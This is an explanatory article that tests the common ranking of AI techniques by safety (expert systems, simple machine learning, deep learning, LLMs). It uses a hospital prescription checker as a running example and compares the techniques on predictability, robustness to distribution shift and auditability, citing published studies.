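# Can AI techniques be ranked by safety? Expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and large language models compared

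## What is being ranked and what "safer" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs to do work otherwise left to human judgement, such as diagnosing a disease, approving a loan or translating a letter. An AI technique is a way of building such programs, and comparisons of danger usually involve four of them. An expert system applies if-then rules that its builders wrote down from human experts. Simple machine learning fits a short formula, or a tree of yes-or-no questions, to past data. Deep learning instead fits a neural network, which has many layers of small arithmetic units and a great many adjustable numbers. A large language model (LLM), the technique behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large neural network that learns to continue text and then, usually, to follow instructions.

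Many people rank expert systems as the safest of the four techniques, followed by machine learning, deep learning and, last, LLMs. To judge this ranking, readers need to know how the techniques work differently and what "safer" means, because people use the word for at least three different claims.

### One prescription checker, built four ways

Suppose a hospital wants software that looks at each new prescription and warns the doctor if it endangers the patient.

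The oldest design is a table of drug pairs that no patient should take together. The program looks up the new drug paired with each drug the patient already takes, and raises an alert if any pair is in the table. A US expert panel drew up one such table, a list of 360 high-priority interacting pairs among 86 drugs, which *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* uses as its reference set. A checker of this kind is a small expert system. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe larger ones in airline autopilots and nuclear power plants, where handcrafted if-then rules determine the action for each situation. A table of drug pairs covers only what its compilers thought to include. *Development and analysis of a SmPC-based machine-readable dataset of contraindications* also reports that many real checkers concentrate on drug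 pairs and do little about dangerous matches of drug and disease, such as a beta-blocker for a patient with severe asthma.

A logistic regression replaces the table with a weighted sum. Bos, Kalkman and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of clinically relevant adverse drug events in surgical patients*, built one for the surgical wards of two Dutch hospitals. They had 6,780 admissions, in 102 of which the patient suffered a serious and potentially preventable drug harm. From 39 candidate variables they kept five:

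z = b₀ + 0.060 × (age in years) + 0.770 (if doctors ordered 20 or more biochemical tests) + 0.604 (if the patient takes heparin in a therapeutic dose) + 1.261 (if the patient takes cardiovascular drugs) + 0.785 (if the patient takes opioids)

Here b₀ is a constant, and the probability of harm is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights were not chosen by hand but fitted to make the harms in the data most probable. Each weight is still easy to interpret. For example, e^0.785 is about 2.2, so opioid use is associated with about 2.2 times the odds of harm. A patient on both opioids and cardiovascular drugs has about 7.7 times the odds of an otherwise identical patient on neither. Bos and colleagues counted anyone above a probability of 1.6% as high-risk. That cut-off caught 80% of the patients who came to harm, but more than 95% of the patients it flagged came to none. Their model identifies high-risk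 patients but does not assess individual prescriptions. To use it in the hospital's checker, one would refit it on past prescriptions, with the new drug among the inputs.

The regression's five inputs cover only a small part of a hospital record. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, objected that picking variables by hand takes much labour and discards the vast majority of the information, so they gave the entire raw record to deep learning models. Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, much as the regression does, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer takes those results as its inputs, and so on until the last layer yields a probability. Training compares each prediction with what happened to the patient and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the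 direction that reduces the error. The models predicted events such as death in hospital and unplanned readmission, but not whether a prescription was dangerous. In 93 or 94 of every hundred random pairs of one patient who died in hospital and one who survived, the model gave the higher score to the patient who died. A checker built this way would use far more of the patient's record than the regression does, but its weights have no individual meaning, so nothing in it corresponds to the regression's 2.2 for opioids.

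The fourth version uses an LLM to read the doctor's notes, because a substantial amount of crucial medication-safety information exists only in narrative form, according to *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*. The LLM receives the notes, the prescription and an instruction to list any dangers. It then writes the warning one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and selecting one. According to *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence*, the essential difference is that the earlier models learned from clinical data to predict a defined outcome, while an LLM learned from general text to predict plausible language. As a result, the warning may pick up an asthma attack that appears in no structured field, but it may also describe a drug interaction that does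 not exist. Clinics have already tried this approach. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* is a randomized trial of an LLM that raised a red alert when it interpreted what the clinician had documented as incorrect or harmful.

### The names overlap

An LLM is a deep neural network, and deep learning is a branch of machine learning, so "machine learning is safer than LLMs" literally compares a category with one of its own members. The ranking makes sense only if "machine learning" means simple machine learning and "deep learning" means deep learning other than LLMs. The boundary between expert systems and machine learning isn't sharp either. A decision tree is a set of if-then rules and can look exactly like an expert system on paper, but its rules are fitted to data instead of written by hand.

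Products also mix techniques. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, describe a real checker for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. It contains 44 rules about the individual patient, 1,129 rules about drug interactions and a CatBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They combined these as follows:

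risk = 1 if any rule fires; otherwise risk = the classifier's estimate that a pharmacist would need to intervene.

The prescription checker combines handwritten rules with a learned model for practical reasons. Rules reliably catch well-defined errors, but they need constant upkeep and miss cases in which several factors combine. A learned model can catch those cases but is hard to interpret. The checker has no single place in the ranking, because a rule may flag one prescription and the model may score the next.

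### Techniques and artefacts

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) distinguish techniques from artefacts in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*. A technique is a method of construction, such as deep learning or evolutionary computing. An artefact is a kind of system defined by what it does, regardless of how it was built, such as a classifier or an agent, which perceives its surroundings and acts on them. They list 14 categories of technique and ten of artefact, with many-to-many links between the two. Techniques are used to make or run artefacts, and the artefact, they write, is "where the real hazards occur".

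The prescription checkers support this. A table of drug pairs can cause harm only when it is used with a patient, a supply of data and a doctor who relies on its alerts or ignores them. When Jeong and colleagues piloted their system, pharmacists judged 87.4% of its 667 alerts technically correct. One fault revealed in the pilot was that the software retrieved outdated laboratory results, and replacing the rules with a neural network would not have fixed that. An alert that applies its rule correctly can also fail to protect a patient if the clinician overrides it. Jeong and colleagues cite a figure that clinicians in large hospitals override 73% of the alerts from South Korea's national prescription-checking system, largely because there are so many.

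People can also make a system safer than its technique would be alone. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied an LLM as an aid to medication safety in 16 clinical specialties. The LLM and a physician together detected more medication errors than either did alone, according to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. An LLM working alone and an LLM working with a physician use the same technique, but they are different systems with different risks.

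The technique still matters. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of two classifiers. Interpretability is likely to be a safety problem for one that uses deep neural networks, but less of a problem for one that uses simple decision trees over the original attributes. Both artefacts are classifiers, so the technique must account for the difference.

Their scheme complicates the usual ranking because it lists "an expert system" as an artefact, among systems that search a knowledge base and retrieve something from it. The nearest technique in their list is knowledge representation and reasoning. The safe end of the ranking is therefore named after a kind of product, while simple machine learning and deep learning are methods of building systems. Expert systems may owe part of their good reputation to the narrow jobs they do, and that part would not carry over to a rule-based program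 with a wider job.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In the simplest version one multiplies the two and adds up over all the harms that could occur:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

A prescription checker can harm patients by missing a dangerous prescription or by raising a false alarm. Jeong and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which doses of newer anticoagulants below the approved level were associated with more strokes and clots, without a matching fall in major bleeding. A checker whose false alarms lead doctors to prescribe smaller doses could therefore injure patients even though it seems cautious.

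Both the probabilities and the severities depend on how a system is used. A pharmacist who reviews every order lowers the probability of a missed danger, and a switch from skin creams to anticoagulants raises the severity. One can list hazards typical of a technique, such as a gap in a table or a drug interaction that an LLM invents, but one can only quantify the risk for a system in use.

### Three meanings of "safer"

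Someone who calls expert systems safer than LLMs may mean that an expert system would do less harm than an LLM on the same task. This comparison changes only the technique and keeps the ward, the patients and the pharmacists the same. A trial could in principle settle the question for one task at a time, but the answer for anticoagulants may not hold for antibiotics.

The speaker may instead be thinking of everything people typically do with each technique, in which case how people use it matters as much as how it works. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tie the importance of a technique's safety issues to how widely society uses the resulting systems, rather than to how many researchers study it. A technique that rarely fails can cause the most total harm if people use it everywhere, and one with serious failures can look harmless because engineers keep it away from patients. Hernández-Orallo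 and colleagues also found, in their analysis of the research literature, that serious attention to a technique's safety came roughly five years after the technique became popular, so a short list of known hazards may only show that few people have looked.

The third claim is that the safety of one technique is easier to demonstrate. This claim is about evidence, and it can be true of a system that does more harm. The 86 drugs on the US panel's list form 3,655 possible pairs. A pharmacist could check them all and confirm that the table flags the 360 it should and no others. The same table would not flag the beta-blocker for the patient with asthma. An LLM that reads the notes might catch it, but nobody can test it on every note a doctor could write. A hospital could therefore have excellent evidence about the more harmful checker and little evidence about the less harmful one. Trials would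 have to show whether this happens, but the possibility means that a technique whose safety is easier to demonstrate is not necessarily less harmful.

### The customary ranking and its advocates

Most of the well-known arguments for the ranking support the claim about demonstration. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine a bank whose mortgage software has no access to applicants' race but still turns down black applicants. If the software is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables with probabilities on the links), an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. This is a good argument about transparency. The discrimination is the same in both cases, but someone is more likely to find the cause in the second. Bostrom and Yudkowsky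 also want predictability, auditability, responsibility and resistance to manipulation, and they do not claim that decision trees are better on all of them.

Luke Muehlhauser described and questioned the broader ranking in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. On what he called "one common view", logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a logic-based system meets its specification. Among the earlier advocates he quoted, Whitby held in 1996 that the safety problems of traditional AI were "as nothing" beside those of neural networks and genetic algorithms. Nusser wrote in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields distrust neural networks even when they score very well on the available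 data, because nobody can prove that they will do well on all possible inputs. Muehlhauser wrote that a logical system with 200 rules may be easier to inspect than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but asked whether the same is true of 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He also asked whether the categories track transparency at all, and how much transparency comes from the user interface.

Horowitz and colleagues come closer to a claim about harm. They judged the machine learning of 2019 too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, because an adversary can fool a neural network with doctored inputs or corrupt its training data. Rule-based systems had already served in nuclear operations for decades. They add that rules can improve reliability in predictable settings but often do poorly in novel ones.

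The boldest ranking is recent and covers all four techniques. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025), a legal scholar's study of cybersecurity, calls symbolic AI, the family that includes expert systems, "fully predictable". In Ludvigsen's account, simple machine learning and smaller neural networks share the risks of LLMs but are "far easier to control". He argues that symbolic AI deduces its answers and so can answer only within what its programmers laid down, while the other techniques infer likely answers from data. He ran no experiment to test this, and his argument doesn't justify the word "fully", because a program with enough rules can follow them exactly and still surprise the people who wrote them.

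### What a meaningful ranking would need

Ranking techniques by safety first requires a stated criterion. One criterion is how few dangerous prescriptions a system lets through, and another is how easily an outside auditor can check it. The drug-pair table could do badly on the first criterion and very well on the second.

The job and the circumstances also have to be the same for both techniques. Let H(T, c) be the quantity the criterion measures, such as expected harm per thousand prescriptions, when technique T does the job in circumstances c. "A is safer than B" then means H(A, c) < H(B, c), with the same c on both sides. Comparing a drug-pair table used by a pharmacist with an LLM that nobody supervises breaks this condition, and so does comparing an autopilot with a chatbot, since they do different jobs.

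It is not always clear what belongs in c. If all four checkers get the same inputs, the LLM must do without the doctor's notes, which were the reason for choosing it. If each technique gets the inputs that suit it best, the result partly reflects differences in the inputs. Either comparison is legitimate, but the two can give different winners, so a ranking is hard to interpret if readers don't know which one it is based on.

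Last, the order should hold under reasonable changes in both the criterion and the circumstances. Muehlhauser's questions are good tests of this. Does the order still hold if the rule base grows from 200 rules to 100,000, or if the neural network gets a better interface? "Reasonable" has to mean changes that users will plausibly meet, such as a new ward, a longer drug list or an extra reviewer, because contrived enough circumstances can reverse almost any ranking. If H(A, c) is lower than H(B, c) in some ordinary circumstances and higher in others, that pair has no general order, though other pairs may have one. The result would be a partial order, in which some pairs are ranked and others are not.

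## Predictability: how well behaviour can be foreseen

Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do on a given input or kind of input. When Ludvigsen calls symbolic AI "fully predictable", this could mean that the system always gives the same output for the same input, that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, that a person can work out the output without running the system, or that the system keeps performing well under distribution shift (when the cases it meets in use differ from those its builders planned for or trained it on). A technique can have one of these properties and lack another, so the customary order should be checked separately for each.

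### Does the same input give the same output?

Looking up a drug pair in a table gives the same result every time. To be equally repeatable, an expert system that chains rules together needs a fixed way of choosing which rule to apply next. In each cycle, its interpreter finds every rule whose conditions match the current facts, picks one (a step called conflict resolution) and carries out its action, which may add or delete facts and so change which rules match. OPS5, a rule language of the 1980s, never applies a rule twice to the same facts. Among the remaining matches, it prefers rules that match the newest facts, then rules with more conditions, and breaks any remaining tie arbitrarily. Once the programmers fix that last choice, the whole run is repeatable.

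The randomness associated with neural networks comes mostly from their training. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. After training, the weights are fixed, and the same patient record produces the same probability each time, as it would in a logistic regression. Trained networks still surprise people for other reasons, discussed below.

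An LLM adds deliberate chance when it writes. It computes a score z for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … )

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The operator sets T, the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. "Temperature zero" is shorthand for always taking the top token, without a random draw.

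Setting the temperature to zero ought to make an LLM as repeatable as a lookup table, but in ordinary use it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text reached Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

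The cause is rounding: computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects every later token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of graphics chips or their version can change answers noticeably even at temperature zero. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working,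 because a rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain.

Any neural network that a server runs in batches has these rounding differences. In a network that predicts deaths in hospital, they would change a late decimal place of the probability, which matters only for a patient whose probability is right at the cut-off. They can affect an LLM more because it uses its scores to choose each token, and later tokens depend on earlier ones.

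Engineers can remove the variation by rewriting the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with the same approach in SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs. SGLang also lets users fix the random seed of each request, which makes the output repeatable even above temperature zero.

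Rules, simple machine learning and deep classifiers tie on repeatability, so the customary order is right only in putting LLMs last, as operators normally run them. A hospital that runs its own LLM can close most of that gap if it accepts slower answers, while one that rents an LLM over the internet depends on its supplier. Repeatability helps investigators reproduce an error, but it does less for patients than it may seem to, because a table that lacks a dangerous drug pair will miss that pair every time.

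### Do small input changes cause small output changes?

The surgical-ward regression of Bos and colleagues shows both smooth and abrupt behaviour. One more year of age multiplies a patient's odds of harm by about 1.06. The twentieth biochemical test multiplies them by about 2.2, while the nineteenth has no effect, because the model's input is only whether doctors ordered 20 or more. Such thresholds cause jumps, and expert systems and decision trees consist largely of them. A rule that halves a dose when a kidney measurement falls below 30 treats 29.9 and 30.1 as different cases. A plain lookup can be even more brittle. The drug-pair table will find no match for the misspelling "warfrin" unless someone has planned for it, whereas an LLM will usually recognise it as warfarin.

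Deep learning owes its bad name here to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to produce a wrong output. To attack an image classifier, one computes for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would increase the error, and then shifts every pixel a little in the harmful direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this works because networks behave too much like linear models, and that linear models have the same weakness. If an attacker shifts each input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight, the weighted sum moves by

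Δz = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The total stays small with five inputs, but a small digit image has 784 pixels, and hundreds of tiny shifts that all push the same way add up to a large change. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the pixels in images of handwritten digits by a quarter of the pixel range, which a person would notice but could still read the digits. The error rate rose to 99.9% for a simpler, linear classifier and to 89.4% for a deep network, although the deep network was more confident in its mistakes.

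Tree-based models are also vulnerable to attack. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, computed the smallest changes that would flip the decisions of boosted trees and random forests on digit images, and found both extremely easy to fool. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, and TabPFN, a neural network for tables, on 49 classification datasets under eight kinds of data manipulation, such as adding noise or poisoned examples. Under the most damaging one, both lost about the same amount, with XGBoost's average score falling from 0.828 to 0.737 and TabPFN's from 0.854 to 0.756. These results don't mean the five-input regression is easy to attack, since an attacker can do little with a patient's age and four yes-or-no facts.

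LLMs respond to how a user phrases a request, a sensitivity that the other techniques mostly lack. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as separators and spacing, made accuracy differ by as much as 76 percentage points for one model, LLaMA-2-13B. Newer work suggests that figures like this overstate the problem. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers as wrong when their wording differed from the expected one. When another LLM judged the meaning of the answers instead, the variation between templates shrank substantially. This is more reassuring for quiz questions than for a hospital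 whose software reads the LLM's answers automatically, where an unexpected wording can itself cause a missed alert.

The usual ranking does not hold for sensitivity to changes in input. A regression with a few inputs has the best claim to first place, because one can calculate the most its output could change for a given change in input. Among the other systems, the number of inputs and the placement of thresholds matter more than the technique. An expert system's output can jump at a threshold where a neural network's would barely change. LLMs can go wrong in one more way, but they also handle misspellings and paraphrases that a lookup would fail to match.

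### Can a person foresee the output without running the system?

Anyone can work out the five-input regression's result for a patient with a pocket calculator, or trace a decision tree of a dozen questions by hand. Small rule sets are just as easy to follow, but rules become harder to predict when they interact. Suppose a dosing program has one rule that halves the dose for patients with poor kidney function and another that keeps the full dose for patients with a recent blood clot. For a patient with both conditions, the outcome depends on how the program resolves conflicts between rules, which is not written in either rule. If someone later adds a more specific rule for patients over 80 with both conditions, that rule may take precedence and change how the program treats some patients, even though the original two rules have not changed.

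The number of pairs that could interact in this way grows with the square of the number of rules. The 44 patient rules in Jeong and colleagues' anticoagulant checker form 946 pairs, and 6,200 rules form more than 19 million. For most pairs, no case satisfies both rules' conditions, but the person adding a rule has to know which existing rules can apply to the same case as the new one.

The figure of 6,200 comes from XCON, one of the best-known commercial expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation used it from 1980 to check customers' computer orders, add missing parts and work out how everything should fit together. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is around 3,100 a year, or 12 per working day, so someone who had memorised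 the whole program would have been out of date on about half of it a year later. XCON performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to change, and Digital was developing a more structured way of writing the rules.

XCON is evidence against the word "fully" in Ludvigsen's claim, though it doesn't show that rules are as opaque as neural networks. An engineer could read and understand any one of its rules, and could trace afterwards how the program reached a configuration, but predicting the configuration was hard. The gap between understanding a program's parts and predicting its output is starker in weather forecasting. Physicists wrote and understand each equation in a conventional forecasting model, yet nobody can say what the model will forecast for Thursday without running it on a supercomputer.

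A neural network is deterministic, but its outputs can still be surprising because nobody chose its response to any particular input. Many different sets of weights fit the training examples about equally well, and they can give different answers for cases that lie between or beyond those examples. Predicting the output means doing the network's arithmetic, which amounts to running it. Boosted trees are similarly hard to predict because each tree is easy to follow but the sum of hundreds is not. The CatBoost classifier in Jeong and colleagues' checker is therefore hardly easier to predict than a small neural network.

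People can also foresee the kind of output without foreseeing the output itself. A drug-pair table can only raise an alert or not, and a mortality classifier can only return a number between 0 and 1, however complicated its internal workings. An LLM can write any text, including a confidently worded warning about a drug that doesn't exist. Engineers can restrict it to a fixed list of alerts, which makes the kind of output nearly as predictable as a classifier's.

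The usual order holds fairly well for small systems. Short rule sets and small regressions or trees are predictable, while deep networks and LLMs aren't. The order holds less well as systems grow. A rule base as large as XCON's is only slightly more predictable than a large learned model, though its output still stays within what its developers wrote. LLMs rank last when they write freely, mainly because so many outputs are possible.

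### Does performance hold under distribution shift?

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested learned models on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks using data in tables. The researchers trained each model on some groups of people or institutions and tested it on others. One task was to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using test patients from admission sources that were not in the training data. The best tuned boosted-tree model lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy on this task. Across the 15 tasks, the loss ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a different region, to 34.5 points, for predicting pupils' answers in different schools. The researchers chose only tasks on which strong models showed a clear change in accuracy, so these figures do not give the average effect of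 moving to a new setting.

The study compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and techniques designed to cope with differences between training data and new data. None consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. Accuracy on familiar cases was strongly correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar ones (0.81 across models and tasks). The drop in accuracy was also correlated, at about 0.7, with how much the frequency of the outcome changed between the familiar and unfamiliar cases. A hospital that moves a model to a ward where harm is three times as common should therefore consider that difference before the choice between trees and neural networks.

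Later studies tested tabular foundation models, neural networks that are trained on a huge number of tables and then given a new task's examples as context. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. It fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, depending mainly on the kind of shift. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on unfamiliar data too, as in TableShift. Loza and colleagues did not test boosted trees, so their study does not show whether shift harms the newer networks' performance more than that of boosted trees. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) covers 14 datasets and reports accuracy losses ranging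 from benign to catastrophic.

*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), one comparison that includes LLMs, tested models when some of their inputs were missing, as when a sensor fails or a new hospital doesn't record a certain test. It replaced each missing number with that input's average from the training data. When 60% of the inputs were missing in yes-or-no tasks, accuracy fell by about 25% for the boosted-tree method LightGBM, 18% for the general-purpose LLM Llama 3 8B, 11% for a standard neural network, and 6% for TabLLM and UniPredict, two LLMs adapted to tables. A small fall is reassuring only if the model was accurate to begin with, because a model that guesses at random can't get much worse. Still, the result shows that tree-based methods aren't always steadier than LLMs when data go missing.

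None of these benchmarks tests handwritten rules, but the yearly turnover in XCON's rules is indirect evidence that shift affects them too. A rule base doesn't adapt when the world changes, so Digital's staff had to update it. An out-of-date drug-pair table has no entry for a drug that came on the market last month, so it gives no warning, and a user can't tell this from an all-clear. Rules do have an advantage here, because a pharmacist can compare the table with a list of newly approved drugs and find the gap before it affects a patient. Nobody can list a neural network's gaps in that way.

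The largest test of handwritten against learned models under shift comes from weather forecasting. A physics-based forecasting model isn't an expert system, since it calculates with equations instead of if-then rules, but people wrote its content in advance rather than having it learn from past weather. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, August 2025) compared such a model, HRES from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with leading deep-learning models. According to the journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were trained on weather from 1979 to 2017, and the third AI model, the version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts, on weather from 1979 to 2019. For every place on land outside the Antarctic and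 every calendar month, the researchers found the highest and lowest values between 1979 and 2017, then selected every moment in 2020 that broke them. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme weather in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the laws of physics let HRES extrapolate where the AI models could not.

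This looked like strong support for the customary order, but work in 2026 has weakened it. The objection concerns how one should score a forecast. If researchers look only at moments when a record occurred, a model that forecasts records all the time looks excellent, because nobody counts its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran additional checks, which still favoured HRES. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, with the lead author of the original study among them, then scored HRES and three AI models in several ways on the same forecasts for 2022. For heat records they found:

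| Model | Share of records missed | Share of its record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms. It scored best when only actual records counted, but considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges when false alarms were also penalised. Neither score is neutral. The second can weigh a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, and a city planning for a heatwave might prefer the opposite. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they forecast one. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*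 (2026) corrected each model's forecasts statistically before scoring them, and found the AI models more informative in most settings, including at thresholds that correspond to records.

The original comparison may also not have been like for like. An AI model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes, whereas HRES forecasts one possible outcome. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, avoided this mismatch by comparing ensembles, in which each system issues many alternative forecasts. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records of 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI ensembles. Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble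 with extrapolation, because they learn from the same historical data, but for heat they were wrong. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, level with the AI ensembles, but its forecasts of the probability of a record still scored worse overall. Wessel and colleagues studied only heat records from one year, so whether physics-based models are better at forecasting cold and wind records remains an open question.

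The evidence does not support the customary order under distribution shift. Neither boosted trees nor neural networks consistently do better, and LLMs adapted to tables held up better than trees when inputs were missing. There is no direct measurement for expert systems. Even a clear advantage for physics-based models in the weather comparison would not carry over to them, because the equations of the atmosphere hold at temperatures nobody has recorded, while a doctor's rule of thumb about last year's drugs may not apply to new ones.

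## Auditability: whether decisions can be traced and checked

Auditability is how well someone can trace, check and contest how a system reached an output. An output can sometimes be traced even if nobody could have predicted it. XCON's engineers, for example, could follow the rules behind a finished configuration even when they could not have foreseen it. Interpretability, which is how far a person can understand a model's workings directly, is only part of what an audit needs, but many published comparisons cover nothing else.

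### What an auditor may need

Suppose the hospital's checker raises no alert for a new prescription, and the patient then has a serious bleed. The investigator needs a trace of that one decision, from the data the checker received to the output it gave. The safety committee has to decide whether to keep the checker, and the next failure may involve a different drug, so it needs to understand the whole model. An outside auditor needs access to the model, its data and the records of its use. The patient needs grounds to object, which is one reason some laws give people a right to an explanation.

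An expert system can log each rule it applies and the facts that triggered it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that such traces were the basis for explanation in early symbolic AI but fell short of what users needed. A log of 300 rule applications shows how the program reached its answer, but a doctor may only want to know which of the patient's conditions mattered. The log also does not reveal bad data. When Jeong and colleagues' anticoagulant checker retrieved outdated laboratory results, a log would have shown the rules working correctly on those results, and only a stored copy of the inputs with their dates would have exposed the fault.

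Learned models leave traces too, since anyone who has kept the patient's record and the model's weights can repeat the calculation. The surgical-ward regression of Bos and colleagues adds a constant and five terms, so an investigator can see at once which terms raised the risk. A deep network performs an enormous number of multiplications, none of which corresponds to a medical reason. An LLM's calculation can also be repeated if the hospital has saved the prompt, the output and the model version, but its trace is as hard to use as a deep network's. The choice of technique therefore affects how informative a trace is more than whether one exists.

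Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sets two conditions for a patient to be able to contest a decision. The explanation must give clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and there must be a way to change the decision if those claims are false. An alert from a drug-pair table meets both conditions because it depends on the patient taking two named drugs and disappears once the doctor shows that the patient has stopped one. The regression meets them for its inputs. If the patient doesn't take opioids after all, the odds of harm fall by a factor of 2.2. The weight itself is harder to dispute because it was calculated from thousands of other patients' records. With a neural network, the patient can correct a wrong input and ask for a new calculation, but has no stated reason to argue against.

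### Two published rankings by interpretability

The best-known ranking is a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed it to researchers who might apply for funding from a new programme. The chart plots learning techniques' prediction accuracy against their explainability. It shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, decision trees as the reverse, and techniques such as random forests in between. The programme aimed to make techniques more explainable without losing accuracy.

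The chart is not based on measurements. The 2016 slides label the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha later called the whole chart "a notional graph". They wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Many researchers believed this, but the chart adds no evidence for it.

The second ranking comes from guidance that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research. A table in ICO's *Annexe 2* grades techniques one by one. These are some of the grades:

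| Technique | Interpretability | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists and sets | Among the highest | Falls as lists get longer or sets larger |
| Linear regression | High | Can fall as the number of inputs grows |
| Decision tree | High | If small enough to follow from end to end |
| Logistic regression | Good | Inputs affect the probability less directly than in linear regression |
| Support vector machine | Low | Depends on the number of inputs |
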